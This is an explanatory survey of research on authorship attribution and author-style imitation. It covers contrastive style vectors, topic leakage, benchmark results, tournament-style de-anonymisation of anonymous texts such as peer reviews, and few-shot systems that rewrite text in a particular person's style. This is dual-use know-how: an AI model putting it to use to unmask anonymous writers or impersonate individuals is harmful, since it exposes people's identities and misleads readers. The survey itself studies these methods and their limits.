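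Newer rewriting methods often generate their own comparison text on the same subject as the author's. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) does this with the abstracts of scientific papers. For each of an author's abstracts, a language model writes a neutral abstract of the same paper. To find the author's style, the method subtracts the model's average internal activity on the neutral abstracts from its average activity on the author's. Subtracting the activity for other authors' abstracts instead would leave content in the difference, because those authors write about other topics.

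Another way to separate style from content is to have the user specify, for each application, which part of the text has to stay the same. The program then treats all the remaining variation as open to change. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) takes this approach to study which features of a text affect an outcome, such as how the wording of a course description affects enrolment. The program can revise the description without changing what the course is about.

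## How do learned style vectors identify an author?

A network can learn to measure style from texts labelled only with their authors' names. In contrastive training, it learns to give similar vectors to texts by the same author and dissimilar vectors to texts by different authors. The distance between two texts' vectors can then be used to compare their styles, even if neither author was in the training data. Mosteller and Wallace, by contrast, had to choose words that distinguished two particular authors.

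### Contrastive training

*Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021) introduced LUAR, a network that turns a collection of one person's writing into a vector of 512 numbers. The collection can be a set of short comments or the paragraphs of one long text. During training, LUAR takes a random run of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each of up to 16 documents. A language model already trained to represent the meaning of sentences turns each excerpt into 768 numbers. Further layers combine the results into one vector and shorten it to 512 numbers. Training adjusts both the language model and these layers.

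Each training step uses 128 randomly chosen authors and two collections by each, or 256 collections in all. The loss for collection i is:

L_i = −log [ exp(z_i · z_j / τ) / Σ exp(z_i · z_k / τ) ]

Here z_i is the vector for collection i, scaled to a length of 1, so z_i · z_j is the cosine similarity of two collections, or 1 minus their cosine distance. Collection j is the other collection by the same author, and the sum runs over all 255 collections k other than i. The temperature τ is 0.01. The fraction in brackets is the correct match's share of the total, and the loss falls as this share approaches 1.

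Suppose there are only three other collections, one by the same author and two by authors B and C:

| Similarity to same author | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Share of correct match | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.119 | 2.127 |

The similarity to the same author never changes, but the loss rises sharply as B gets closer. Author C has almost no effect. Dividing the similarities by a temperature of 0.01 multiplies the gaps between them by 100, so training concentrates on the authors who are hardest to tell apart. At a temperature of 1, the share would be 0.361 in the top row and 0.352 in the bottom row, so training would do little to separate B from the true author.

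Rivera Soto and colleagues trained separate versions of the program on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and fan fiction (stories that fans set in the world of an existing book, film or series). They tested each version on authors it had not been trained on. Given one collection of texts, the program ranked a large pool of other collections by their similarity to it. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the one correct match ranked in the top eight.

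| Test texts | Trained on Reddit | Trained on Amazon | Trained on fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 65.6 | 23.7 | 12.1 |
| Amazon | 68.9 | 82.5 | 28.9 |
| Fan fiction | 41.6 | 36.4 | 50.9 |

Despite its title, "Learning Universal Authorship Representations" concluded that such networks do not learn universal features of authorship. The version trained on Reddit transferred best, partly because it had a million authors. With 100,000 Reddit authors, its score on fan fiction fell to 36.7, about the same as the Amazon version with 100,000. Reddit users also seem to write about a wider range of topics. A simple comparison of the words in two collections, which mostly measures topic, scored 10.3 on Reddit and 31.6 on Amazon. Topic therefore helps less on Reddit, and the network has to find other signals.

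### From a distance to a decision

An attributor decides that two texts have the same author if the distance between their style vectors is below a threshold. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, compared six public models to choose one for judging imitations. They used Amazon reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 people. No reviewer had two reviews in the same product category, so a shared product could not reveal that two reviews had the same author. Each test used 2,144 pairs of reviews by the same person and 2,144 pairs by different people, and they repeated the test ten times with new pairs.

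Two of the models, LUAR-MUD and LUAR-CRUD, are versions of LUAR trained on different collections of Reddit comments. Two more are copies of these, repackaged for a common software library. STAR is a similar network trained on social media, blogs and books. In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) trained Style-Embedding with a method designed to reduce the influence of topic.

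| Model | AUC | Threshold | Mean distance, same author | Mean distance, different authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR-MUD | 0.961 | 0.265 | 0.197 | 0.371 |
| LUAR-CRUD | 0.955 | 0.200 | 0.148 | 0.282 |
| STAR | 0.936 | 0.196 | 0.138 | 0.293 |
| LUAR-MUD, repackaged | 0.890 | 0.396 | 0.330 | 0.478 |
| LUAR-CRUD, repackaged | 0.890 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.482 |
| Style-Embedding | 0.876 | 0.121 | 0.078 | 0.330 |

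AUC stands for "area under the curve", and the curve plots correct matches against false ones at every threshold. It equals the probability that a random same-author pair is closer than a random different-author pair. Suppose three same-author pairs have distances of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30, and three different-author pairs have distances of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45. The same-author pair is closer in eight of the nine comparisons, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

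With LUAR-MUD, a distance threshold of 0.265 would attribute two reviews 0.22 apart to one person and two reviews 0.31 apart to different people. Same-author and different-author distances overlap, so some of these judgments are wrong. Gupta and Ishihara report that the averages of the two groups are about 2.5 standard deviations apart. If both groups followed bell curves with the same spread, the threshold would misjudge about 12% of all pairs and about 7% of the different-author pairs. An investigator who compared one anonymous review with 1,000 people who had not written it would then get about 70 false matches, so a threshold that works well for a single pair is too loose for a long list of suspects.

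A threshold also applies only to the model it was set for. In the repackaged LUAR-MUD, two reviews by the same author are 0.330 apart on average, a distance that would indicate different authors in the original LUAR-MUD. Other kinds of writing may need a new threshold too, because Gupta and Ishihara set theirs on reviews of one length from one website.

### When topic passes for style

A network trained contrastively can lower its loss by using anything that distinguishes authors, including their usual subjects. Tests in which each author keeps to one topic do not reveal this reliance on subject matter, known as content leakage.

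Bischoff, Deckers and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis*, used fan fiction to show the problem. In the training texts, one author wrote only about one fictional world and a second author only about another. In the test texts, the two authors swapped worlds. One attribution method counted runs of three characters and combined the evidence much as Mosteller and Wallace did. It was right 100% of the time when the worlds stayed the same and 44.6% after the swap, which is worse than guessing. It had learned the vocabulary of the worlds, so it tended to choose the wrong author when they were swapped.

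Bischoff and colleagues tried two ways to suppress domain style, their term for the features of a genre or subject. The first was a rule from earlier work that masks words with asterisks. Without masking, a stronger attributor's accuracy fell from 98.9% to 67.4% after the swap. With masking, it fell from 97.4% to 89.2%. The second was adversarial training, in which an adversary tried to predict the fictional world from the style vector. This requires some texts in which each author writes about the other's world, so they added a few and ran a milder test. In that test, the adversarial network lost 3.9 percentage points after the swap and the masking rule lost 3.6, but the rule was more accurate, at 94.5% compared with 86.9%.

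The adversary seemed to remove the topic. A new classifier trained on the finished vectors correctly identified the fictional world 51.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, whereas Elazar and Goldberg's new classifiers had recovered much of what their adversary was meant to remove. But the method needed about 100,000 words by each author in each world, and few real investigations would have that much text.

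### Pairs matched for topic

Wegmann and colleagues changed the training examples instead. Each example contains three Reddit comments: a starting comment, another by the same author, and one by a different author in the same conversation as the starting comment. Since the two people are discussing the same thing, topic can't separate them. The researchers built 210,000 such examples from 100 communities. For comparison, they trained another version on examples where the different author's comment could come from anywhere in the collection.

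| Training | AUC, different authors chosen at random | AUC, different authors in the same conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No control for topic | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Matched by conversation | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The uncontrolled version does better when topic helps identify the author, but without that help it scores little higher than the language model it started from, which scored 0.53 without any training on authorship. The matched version loses some accuracy on ordinary pairs because it makes less use of topic, but it does almost as well within a conversation as outside it.

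Wegmann and colleagues also tested directly whether a network matches sentences by style or by content. Given an informal sentence, the network must match it with either an informal sentence about something else or a formal paraphrase of the original. Guessing scores 0.50. The untrained language model scored 0.05 because it nearly always chose the paraphrase. Training without topic control raised the score to 0.24, and training with matching by conversation raised it to 0.42, so even the best version matched by content more often than by style.

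Groups of comments with similar vectors reflected small writing habits. In one group, 97% of the comments had no final punctuation mark. Another contained most of the comments that used a lower-case "i" for "I", and in a third, 90% used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. A curly apostrophe can depend on the writer's phone or software, so this habit might disappear when the writer changes device. Some content also helps tell writers apart within a conversation, as when one mentions "my husband" and another "my wife".

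### Synthetic sentences that differ only in style

Matching by conversation controls the topic only roughly. *StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which both comments by the same author are about a Spider-Man game and the comment by a different author is not, so topic alone would identify the same-author pair.

They replaced such accidents with sentences written to order. They chose 40 features of style, including active voice, contractions, long words and emojis, and had GPT-4 write 100 pairs of sentences for each. One sentence of each pair has the feature, and the other is a close paraphrase without it. A training example might start from an active sentence about a handbag. Its match is an active sentence about tropical diseases, and its non-match is the handbag sentence in the passive. The network has to ignore the handbag to get the answer right. The loss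 for each example is:

L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 0.1)

Here a is the starting sentence, p the match, n the non-match and d the squared distance between two vectors. If d(a, p) is 0.30 and d(a, n) is 0.35, the loss is 0.05. The loss is zero when d(a, n) is at least 0.1 greater than d(a, p).

Patel and colleagues trained StyleDistance on an equal mixture of these examples and those of Wegmann and colleagues. On a version of the style-against-content test that gives equal weight to five features, it scored 0.29, compared with 0.22 for Wegmann and colleagues' model and 0.03 for LUAR. A version trained only on synthetic sentences scored 0.31. When Patel and colleagues removed the tested features and similar ones from the synthetic training data, its score fell to 0.18, so the network partly generalises to features of style it has not been trained on. On authorship verification tests from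 the PAN competitions of 2011 to 2015, StyleDistance had an average AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.56 for Wegmann and colleagues' model, but this is still only weak evidence about whether any one pair of texts shares an author.

### What the 2026 benchmark found

Until recently, each research group tested its style vectors on different data. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on 96 datasets and found that none was best overall. Some of its verification tests have three levels, from easy pairs in which topic reveals the author to hard pairs in which it does not. The table gives AUC for each of these levels and mean reciprocal rank for retrieval, the task of finding an author's other texts in a large pool. The last two rows are a general-purpose model of meaning and a count of function words.

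| Model | Easy pairs | Medium pairs | Hard pairs | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR-CRUD | 0.866 | 0.759 | 0.612 | 77.6 |
| STAR | 0.884 | 0.760 | 0.583 | 67.0 |
| StyleDistance | 0.755 | 0.692 | 0.622 | 49.6 |
| Style-Embedding | 0.794 | 0.707 | 0.656 | 45.9 |
| Jina Embeddings v3 | 0.888 | 0.689 | 0.448 | 47.4 |
| Function words | 0.684 | 0.583 | 0.523 | 43.1 |

The model of meaning beats every style model in the table on the easy pairs but does worse than guessing on the hard ones. LUAR-CRUD is far ahead at retrieval, where an author's usual subjects can help. The two models with topic-controlled training lead on hard pairs, but the best reaches only 0.656. An investigator comparing a suspect's emails with an anonymous letter on another subject is closer to the hard case, so LUAR-CRUD's high retrieval score would be a poor guide to how reliable that comparison is. Wang, Aggazzotti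 and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, called the problem of automatically separating style from content "possibly insurmountable", and the remedies so far have reduced it but not solved it.

Some of the rankings are fragile. StyleDistance leads on STEB's measure of independence from content, but its training data included two of the eleven datasets behind that measure. Without them, its lead over Style-Embedding shrinks to about two points. In tests on Dutch, Greek and Spanish texts, the top model depended on whether long documents were cut short or their vectors were averaged over the whole text.

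### Language models as attributors

A large language model can also read two texts and judge whether one person wrote both. STEB reports that on a small retrieval task, LUAR-CRUD ranked the true author first 83% of the time, compared with 59% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and it used less than 1/750 of the computation.

Style vectors depend more on the language of their training data. *SeenRef* (Jung and An, 2026) tested attributors on Korean forum comments, mostly using pairs by different authors from the same discussion page. Public style vectors did little better than guessing. An attributor that Jung and An trained on Korean text had an AUC of 0.826. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher with no special training for the task, though the comments may have been in its original training data.

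Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, combined the two approaches, using vectors for a fast search and a language model for the close comparisons. Their system first keeps the 2,000 candidate texts whose vectors are nearest to that of the anonymous text. The language model then compares the anonymous text with ten candidates at a time and picks the two most likely to be by the same author. The winners form new groups, so 2,000 candidates become 400, then 80, then 16. Candidates earn points in each round they survive, and later rounds count for more. The system runs this tournament five times with new random groups and ranks the candidates by their total points, so a true match can lose one comparison and still finish near the top. But if the vector search misses the true match, the language model cannot recover it.

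Zhang and Zhang tested the system on anonymous peer reviews from a machine-learning conference, emails by 174 authors at the energy company Enron, and posts by 1,500 bloggers. A test succeeded if at least one other text by the same author appeared near the top of the ranking. The chance figures for emails and blogs below are calculated from the sample sizes.

| Texts | Success in top 5 | Success in top 20 | Top 20 by chance |
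|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 28% | 44% | 0.13% |
| Emails | 74% | 88% | about 11% |
| Blog posts | 74% | 94% | about 1% |

On the blogs, success in the top 20 fell from 94% to 68% when Zhang and Zhang replaced the elimination rounds with a single round. These tests used the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is far behind the best models of late 2026, so a current system would probably do better.

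The blog result may depend a lot on subject matter, since people who blog about the same things every week are easy to match without analyzing their prose. The vectors in the first stage came from a general sentence-embedding model, the kind that performs poorly on STEB's hard pairs. On the same collection of blogs, Jung and An found that counts of short character sequences, a common measure of style, had an AUC only 0.002 higher than a measure of content alone.

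The peer-review test more closely resembles a real attack on anonymity, but it is small. Reviewers' identities are secret, so nine volunteers submitted 25 of their own reviews and reported how many of their other reviews the system had found. With so few cases, the true success rate in the top 20 could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 63%. Reviewers also tend to receive papers in their own field, which gives the system a clue besides style. Unlike a frontier model that recognises a writer from a single text, the tournament only links anonymous reviews to one another. To name a reviewer, an attacker would still need a signed text by the same person among the candidates.

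## How can a system learn to write like one particular person?

Parallel data, meaning pairs of sentences that say the same thing in different styles, is rarely available for individual writers. Since 2020, researchers have mostly used a program to make these pairs. It rewrites each of a person's sentences in plain language, and a second program learns to turn the plain version back into the original. This approach has largely replaced attempts to store style and content in separate vectors. Later systems adapted it to people who have left only a few short texts.

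### Paraphrasing there and back

*Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) describes a system called STRAP. Its first program, the paraphraser, is a copy of the language model GPT-2 further trained to reword sentences. Given a collection of Bible verses, it writes a plain version of each one. The results are pseudo-parallel data, pairs in which a person wrote one half and a machine wrote the other. A second copy of GPT-2, the inverse paraphraser, then learns to produce the verse from the plain version, which requires supplying what the paraphraser removed, such as "thou" and "hast".

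Giving a new sentence a biblical style takes both programs. One of Krishna and colleagues' examples starts with a line from their Shakespeare collection:

1. The original is "Have you importuned him by any means?"
2. The paraphraser writes "did you ever try to import him?"
3. The inverse paraphraser writes "hast thou ever tried to import him?"

The second step added the biblical wording, but the first had already paraphrased "importuned", which means pestered, incorrectly. The inverse paraphraser receives only the plain version, so it could not correct the mistake. Krishna and colleagues give this as an example of a common failure. In a more successful case, STRAP turned "Need you my help?" into the tweet "Are yall okay? Like do you need my help??"

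The paraphrasing step is necessary even when the input is easy to understand, because the inverse paraphraser has learned to convert only plain text. On Shakespeare and modern English, a classifier assigned 71.7% of STRAP's rewrites to the target style. When Krishna and colleagues gave the inverse paraphraser the original sentences instead of paraphrases, the share fell to 40.1%.

The paraphraser also has to reword thoroughly, or the old style will survive in the plain version. Krishna and colleagues started with 50 million sentence pairs made by machine translation. They removed pairs whose two sentences shared too many words, had those words in a similar order, or differed in meaning, and trained on the remaining 75,000. Without this filtering, 49.7% of rewrites were in the target style.

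Krishna and colleagues' main measure multiplies each sentence's scores for style, meaning and fluency, then averages the products on a scale of 0 to 100. On the Shakespeare data, STRAP scored 34.7 and the back-translation model of Subramanian and colleagues scored 14.6. When people rated meaning and fluency, STRAP scored 47.3 and the other model 7.3. On formal and informal sentences, a program that only copied its input or returned a random sentence in the target style scored far below two real systems on this measure, but it had narrowly beaten both when Krishna and colleagues averaged the three scores separately.

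STRAP needs a lot of text in the target style. Its Shakespeare collection had 27,500 sentences. It also needs a separate inverse paraphraser for each style. A single model for several styles scored 24.8 on the Shakespeare data, compared with 34.7 for the model trained only on that style.

### Imitating someone from sixteen posts

Patel, Andrews and Callison-Burch (2022), in *Low-Resource Authorship Style Transfer*, tried to imitate ordinary Reddit users from 16 posts each, or about 500 tokens per person. STRAP's smallest training set had about 290,000 tokens, and when it was trained on only about 500, its output lost most of the original meaning.

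The paper's own method, STYLL, requires no training. A language model first paraphrases the 16 posts in a neutral style and lists a few adjectives that describe the person's writing. It then receives the neutral and original versions as examples, followed by a neutral paraphrase of the new text, and continues the pattern by rewriting that text in the person's style. Language models can often learn a task from examples in their input, which researchers call in-context learning.

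STYLL copied the more visible habits well. For a user who wrote in capitals, it changed "That short throw was nice." to "IT WAS A GOOD SHORT THROW". Another user often linked to sources, and STYLL imitated this by inventing a link.

### The away and toward scores

Sixteen posts are too few to train a reliable classifier for each person, so Patel and colleagues measured the results with LUAR's style vectors. They computed one vector each for the original author's posts (the source), the chosen person's posts (the target) and the rewritten posts (the output). The away score measures how far the output has moved from the source, and the toward score measures how much closer it has come to the target. Their formulas simplify to ratios of angles, where θ(x, y) is the angle between two vectors:

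away = min(θ(output, source), θ(target, source)) / θ(target, source)

toward = max(θ(source, target) − θ(output, target), 0) / θ(source, target)

Suppose the source and target are 60° apart, and the output is 45° from the source and 48° from the target. The away score is 45/60, or 0.75, so the output is three-quarters as far from the source as the target is. The toward score is (60 − 48)/60, or 0.20, so the output is only a fifth closer to the target than the source is. The scores can differ this much because the vectors have hundreds of dimensions, and most directions away from one author do not lead to another.

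A third score measures whether the original and the rewrite imply each other, as judged by a separate model. A copy of the input scores 1, and one of the target's own posts, which is about something else, scores 0. The joint score combines all three:

joint = √(√(away × toward) × meaning)

With a meaning score of 0.60, the example has a joint score of √(0.387 × 0.60), or about 0.48. Copying the input or returning one of the target author's posts gives a joint score of 0.

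STYLL's better version had toward scores of only 0.11 to 0.16 and joint scores of 0.34 to 0.40 on three sets of Reddit users. Patel and colleagues also wrote a simple rule-based program that matched the target's capitals, contractions, punctuation and emoji and swapped in synonyms from the target's posts. It came close to STYLL on one set, the randomly chosen users, with a joint score of 0.32 compared with 0.34. The gap was wider when every user wrote about college football, with 0.25 for the program and 0.40 for STYLL.

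### What a neutral paraphrase removes

It is easy to get a high away score without imitating the target author. In *AuthorMix*, Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite passages from ten source authors in a neutral, encyclopaedic tone. They then used STAR's style vectors to compare the results with those authors and ten target novelists. The neutral versions had an away score of 0.91, a toward score of 0.01 and a meaning score of 0.79.

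The away score shows that the model did more than swap a few synonyms. On average, the neutral version was about 91% as far from the source author as a different novelist was. Thillainathan and colleagues take this as evidence of strong style removal, which they needed because their training pairs start from neutral text. But the away score measures only distance, not its cause, so it does not mean that 91% of the author's style had gone. In another experiment, a version of their system broke down and produced almost empty outputs, which also had an away score of about 1.0.

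An author's habits may also survive paraphrasing in a form that a particular style network does not detect. Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise 11 styles, including tweets, Joyce and the Bible. It was right 88.9% of the time on original sentences and 42.5% on paraphrases. After they retrained it on paraphrases, it was right 65.8% of the time, compared with about 9% for random guessing. Some of the apparent loss of style therefore came from the classifier's unfamiliarity with paraphrased text. Those styles are much easier to tell apart than two private individuals, so the test doesn't show how much of one person's style remains. A writer who wants to hide would need to know how well a paraphrase works against an attributor that has adapted to paraphrasing, which the away score does not measure.

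The toward score of 0.01 also does not rule out a drift towards the language model's own default style, though Thillainathan and colleagues argue that it does. The targets were novelists such as Agatha Christie and Joseph Conrad, and a text could move towards chatbot prose without moving towards any of them.

### Steering a model with a style vector

STYLL sends a long set of examples to a language model for every rewrite. In *TinyStyler*, Horvitz, Patel and colleagues (2024) instead trained one small model, with 800 million parameters, to write in any style. They paraphrased 8 million Reddit comments and computed a style vector for each original. The model learned to rebuild each comment from the paraphrase and the vector. To imitate a new person, the program gives the model the average of the style vectors of that person's posts.

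The vectors came from Wegmann and colleagues' Style-Embedding to limit content leakage, in which the model could take subject matter from the vectors as well as style.

Horvitz and colleagues then had the model rewrite posts for 160,000 random pairs of Reddit users, with several attempts at each. They used automatic scores for style and meaning to select about 40,000 good results, and trained the model on these to turn an original directly into a rewrite, without a paraphraser. For randomly chosen users, this training raised the meaning score from 0.31 to 0.59 and lowered the toward score from 0.15 to 0.13.

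TinyStyler had joint scores of 0.36 to 0.45 on Patel and colleagues' three sets of Reddit users, compared with 0.30 to 0.33 for GPT-4. Its rewrites still sometimes changed the meaning slightly. For example, when asked to put "is mayonnaise an instrument?" in the style of Barack Obama's speeches, it turned the question into the statement "This makes me wonder if mayonnaise is an instrument."

ASTRAPOP, a 2024 system by Liu, Agarwal and May, uses style vectors as a reward. Its model first learns to rebuild texts from paraphrases, given samples of the author's writing. It then writes several versions of a rewrite, and further training makes the versions that score better on style more likely. This method can train a model towards any numerical measure, but the model may learn to raise the score while making the text worse.

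Shin, Jeon and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *HyperStyler* when they retrained ASTRAPOP on a smaller model. On blog posts, the retrained version had the highest toward score in their main comparison, 0.255, but a meaning score of 0.014. With the larger model that Liu and colleagues had used, the meaning score was 0.569.

HyperStyler is their answer to a different problem, which is that the average of a person's style vectors may match none of the ways that person writes. It compares the text it has to rewrite with each of the person's samples and gives the more relevant ones more weight:

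z = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₖsₖ

Here s₁ to sₖ are the style vectors of the samples, and the weights α add up to 1. Suppose three samples have relevance scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are proportional to e², e¹ and e⁰, which makes them 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A plain average would give each sample 0.33.

The system can learn these weights because it trains by rebuilding sentences from their paraphrases, where the best style vector is known to be the original sentence's own. In a test on such reconstructions, the cosine similarity between the chosen vector and the true one averaged 0.82, compared with 0.58 for the plain average.

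A second network turns z into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves while the model's own weights stay fixed. Each new combination of text and author therefore gets its own adapter. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* also uses a network to predict adapter weights and, as an alternative, tries a steering vector, which shifts the model's internal activity.

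Replacing HyperStyler's weighted vector with a plain average cut its toward score on Reddit from 0.152 to 0.099 but raised its meaning score from 0.578 to 0.706, so a more distinctive style still means losing some content. The system also tends to shorten or lengthen a text to fit the person's usual length. It once lengthened a short complaint about early-season sports rankings by inventing a remark that AJ Green is a good player.

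### Mixing the styles of well-documented authors

Thillainathan and colleagues built a library of adapters instead. They chose ten authors with more than 2,000 texts each, including Jane Austen, Mark Twain and Virginia Woolf. Using the same back-and-forth paraphrasing as STRAP, they trained one adapter per author. To imitate a new person from 16 sentences, AuthorMix uses style vectors to find the library authors whose writing is most similar and mixes their adapters:

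change to layer j = M₁ⱼ × (change by author 1) + M₂ⱼ × (change by author 2) + …

The model has 32 layers, or successive stages of calculation, so with four library authors there are only 128 mixing weights M to learn. The adapters and the model stay unchanged.

The system learns the weights by trial and error. It rewrites sentences by other authors and receives a reward of √(toward × meaning) for each attempt. For example, a toward score of 0.20 and a meaning score of 0.60 give a reward of 0.35.

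The weights can be negative, so the mixture can subtract one author's habits at some layers while adding another's. When Thillainathan and colleagues allowed only positive weights, the average joint score fell from 0.34 to 0.01. The number of authors also matters. A single adapter scored 0.17, and mixtures of seven or more did worse than a mixture of four.

AuthorMix received 16 sentences by each of the ten published authors it was meant to imitate, including Arthur Conan Doyle and Agatha Christie. This does not fully reproduce the case of an unknown writer, because the underlying language model may already have been trained on their books. Patel and colleagues had earlier made the same point about experiments that imitated Shakespeare from 100 examples. The comparisons did not include emails or social media posts.

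### Data, cost and scores

The table compares the systems on two tests. The Reddit scores are averages over the three sets of users. Those for STRAP come from Patel and colleagues, and most of the others come from Shin and colleagues. The novelist scores come from Thillainathan and colleagues, who left the away score out of the joint score and used STAR instead of LUAR, so the two columns are not comparable with each other. A range means the score depended on the underlying language model.

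| System | Text by the person | Training | Joint score, Reddit | Joint score, novelists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRAP | Tens of thousands of sentences | A new model for each style | 0.03 with 16 posts | Not tested |
| STYLL | 16 texts | None | 0.21–0.37 | 0.16–0.27 |
| Prompted GPT-5.4 (Reddit) or GPT-5.1 (novelists) | 16 texts | None | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| ASTRAPOP | 5 to 16 texts | 69 hours on two GPUs | 0.17–0.33 | 0.29 |
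| TinyStyler | 16 texts | 8 million comments, 46 hours on two GPUs | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| HyperStyler | 16 texts | 7.5 million comments, 45 hours on two GPUs | 0.42 | Not tested |
| AuthorMix | 16 sentences | 2 hours on one GPU for each library author, then 40 minutes for each new person | Not tested | 0.34 |

GPUs are the processors that run most neural networks. Shin and colleagues reported the training times for ASTRAPOP, TinyStyler and HyperStyler, using their own Reddit data. The three systems that train on large collections or a library of authors do most of their computing once, and then need little more to imitate another person. TinyStyler took 0.8 seconds per rewrite and HyperStyler 1.0, while GPT-5.4 took 8.5.

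The leads in both columns are small. In Shin and colleagues' study, human judges thought 61% of the time that HyperStyler's rewrite sounded more like the target than the original did, compared with 59% for TinyStyler. With a different underlying language model, AuthorMix scored 0.31 on the novelists, the same as TinyStyler.

### How far the scores depend on the style network

All these scores depend on the network that produces the vectors. AuthorMix's reward used STAR, so Thillainathan and colleagues scored the outputs again with a second style network, CAV. They trained CAV to ignore topic and had not used it to build the system.

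| Output | Toward, STAR | Toward, CAV |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral paraphrase | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Prompted GPT-5.1 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| STYLL | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| TinyStyler | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| AuthorMix | 0.16 | 0.35 |

With CAV in place of STAR, STYLL went from the lowest score of any transfer system to the highest. AuthorMix still had the best joint score, at 0.50 compared with 0.45 for STYLL, so its lead did not depend on STAR. But a neutral paraphrase, which imitates nobody, scored nearly as high under CAV as GPT-5.1 did with 16 samples of the author's writing. A toward score is therefore hard to interpret without a neutral paraphrase's score to compare it with.

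Human judges have not settled which network is right. In Thillainathan and colleagues' study, judges' ratings of meaning had a correlation of 0.47 with the automatic meaning score, but their judgements of style had a correlation of only 0.10 with the toward score, which was not statistically significant. The judges also agreed poorly with one another about style. Patel and colleagues had also found style hard for people to judge. When they asked people which of two Reddit users had written a genuine post, people were right 77.6% of the time and LUAR was right 84% of the time.

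### Which texts stand for the author

A system's score also depends on the reference texts, the samples that represent the author. STYLL, TinyStyler and AuthorMix were all scored against the same texts they had received as examples, so a system that copied one of its examples would look very close to the author. Horvitz and colleagues steered TinyStyler with one style network and scored it with another, but they still used the example texts as the reference.

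In November 2026, Jung and An tested how closely a language model could imitate individual writers. They took 294 comments from Korean Wikipedia discussion pages, each by a different person, and had a language model reduce each one to a list of points. For each person, they trained an adapter on up to eight of that person's other comments and used it to generate a new version of the comment from the list. They could then compare the imitation with the real comment.

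Their Korean attributor then compared both versions with other texts by that person. With a text from the adapter's training as the reference, the imitation scored 0.32 below the real comment. With the average of four texts that the adapter had never seen, it scored 0.70 below. Jung and An call the difference the inflation index:

inflation = −0.32 − (−0.70) = 0.38

The attributor's scale is not calibrated, so the direction of the change means more than its size. The same thing happened with LUAR on English comments. The imitations scored higher than the authors' own writing when the references were training texts, and about the same when the references were not.

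Copying whole passages does not explain the inflation. One adapter reproduced its training texts in 95.5% of cases when given the lists of points for those texts, and another did so in 1.7%, but both had about the same inflation. Stopping training early made the inflation undetectable, but about a third of the outputs were then unusable because they were empty, repetitive or never finished.

SeenRef, the procedure that Jung and An propose, scores each output against several unseen texts and reports how much the score changes. They make three recommendations:

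- Evaluators should not use a system's training texts as references.
- They should average the score over several unseen texts by the author and report how many they used.
- Where the author's own text on the same content exists, they should compare the output with it directly, and include an adapter trained on someone else and the untrained model as controls.

Jung and An did not rescore the published systems, so their results do not show that the scores in the table are too high. They found no inflation when they scored TinyStyler with LUAR, but they did find some when they scored it with Style-Embedding, the network that steers TinyStyler. A small-scale rerun of AuthorMix showed no inflation, but it used much less training than the original.

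They also ran controls to test how personal the imitation is. With the real comment as the reference, an adapter trained on the right person scored higher than one trained on a different person for 70.6% of the comments. In another experiment, they trained a shared adapter on many people and then added one for each individual. The individual adapters brought the text no closer to the real comment, measured by shared runs of characters. Much of the improvement over an untrained model therefore came from learning how people write on Wikipedia discussion pages in general.

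Training an adapter may not be necessary either. Jung and An gave the same eight texts as examples to GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model than those in the table. Their attributor could not distinguish its output from the adapter's. GPT-6.1 Sol's output also shared more runs of characters with the real comment than the adapter's did, although the model may have seen these public comments in its original training.

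## How well does automatic rewriting hide an author?

Obfuscation works if an attributor with samples of the author's earlier writing can no longer identify the author, and if readers still get the message. The text does not have to resemble anyone else's writing. A high away score, such as the 0.91 for Thillainathan and colleagues' neutral paraphrases, does not show that either condition is met. The earliest good evidence that hiding is possible comes from people who disguised their writing by hand.

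### Disguise by hand

For *Adversarial Stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) paid 45 people through an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person submitted at least 6,500 words of formal writing, such as school essays and work reports, and then wrote two new passages of about 500 words each. In one, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their writing style, with no advice on how to do it. In the other, they narrated their day in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy, after reading 2,500 words of *The Road*. The job took about an hour on average, and the writers generally knew nothing about stylometry. Twelve volunteers had done the same tasks for an earlier study.

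Brennan and colleagues then tried to identify the writers with three methods. One used nine simple measurements, such as average sentence length. Another compared word choices where English offers many synonyms. The third was a support vector machine classifier with 557 measurements, 403 of them rates of function words. On ordinary writing, all three did far better than guessing, with the best accuracy over 95%. On the disguised descriptions, only the support vector machine did better than guessing. The imitations also hid their writers, and when McCarthy was among the candidates, the methods attributed the imitations to him up to 67% of the time.

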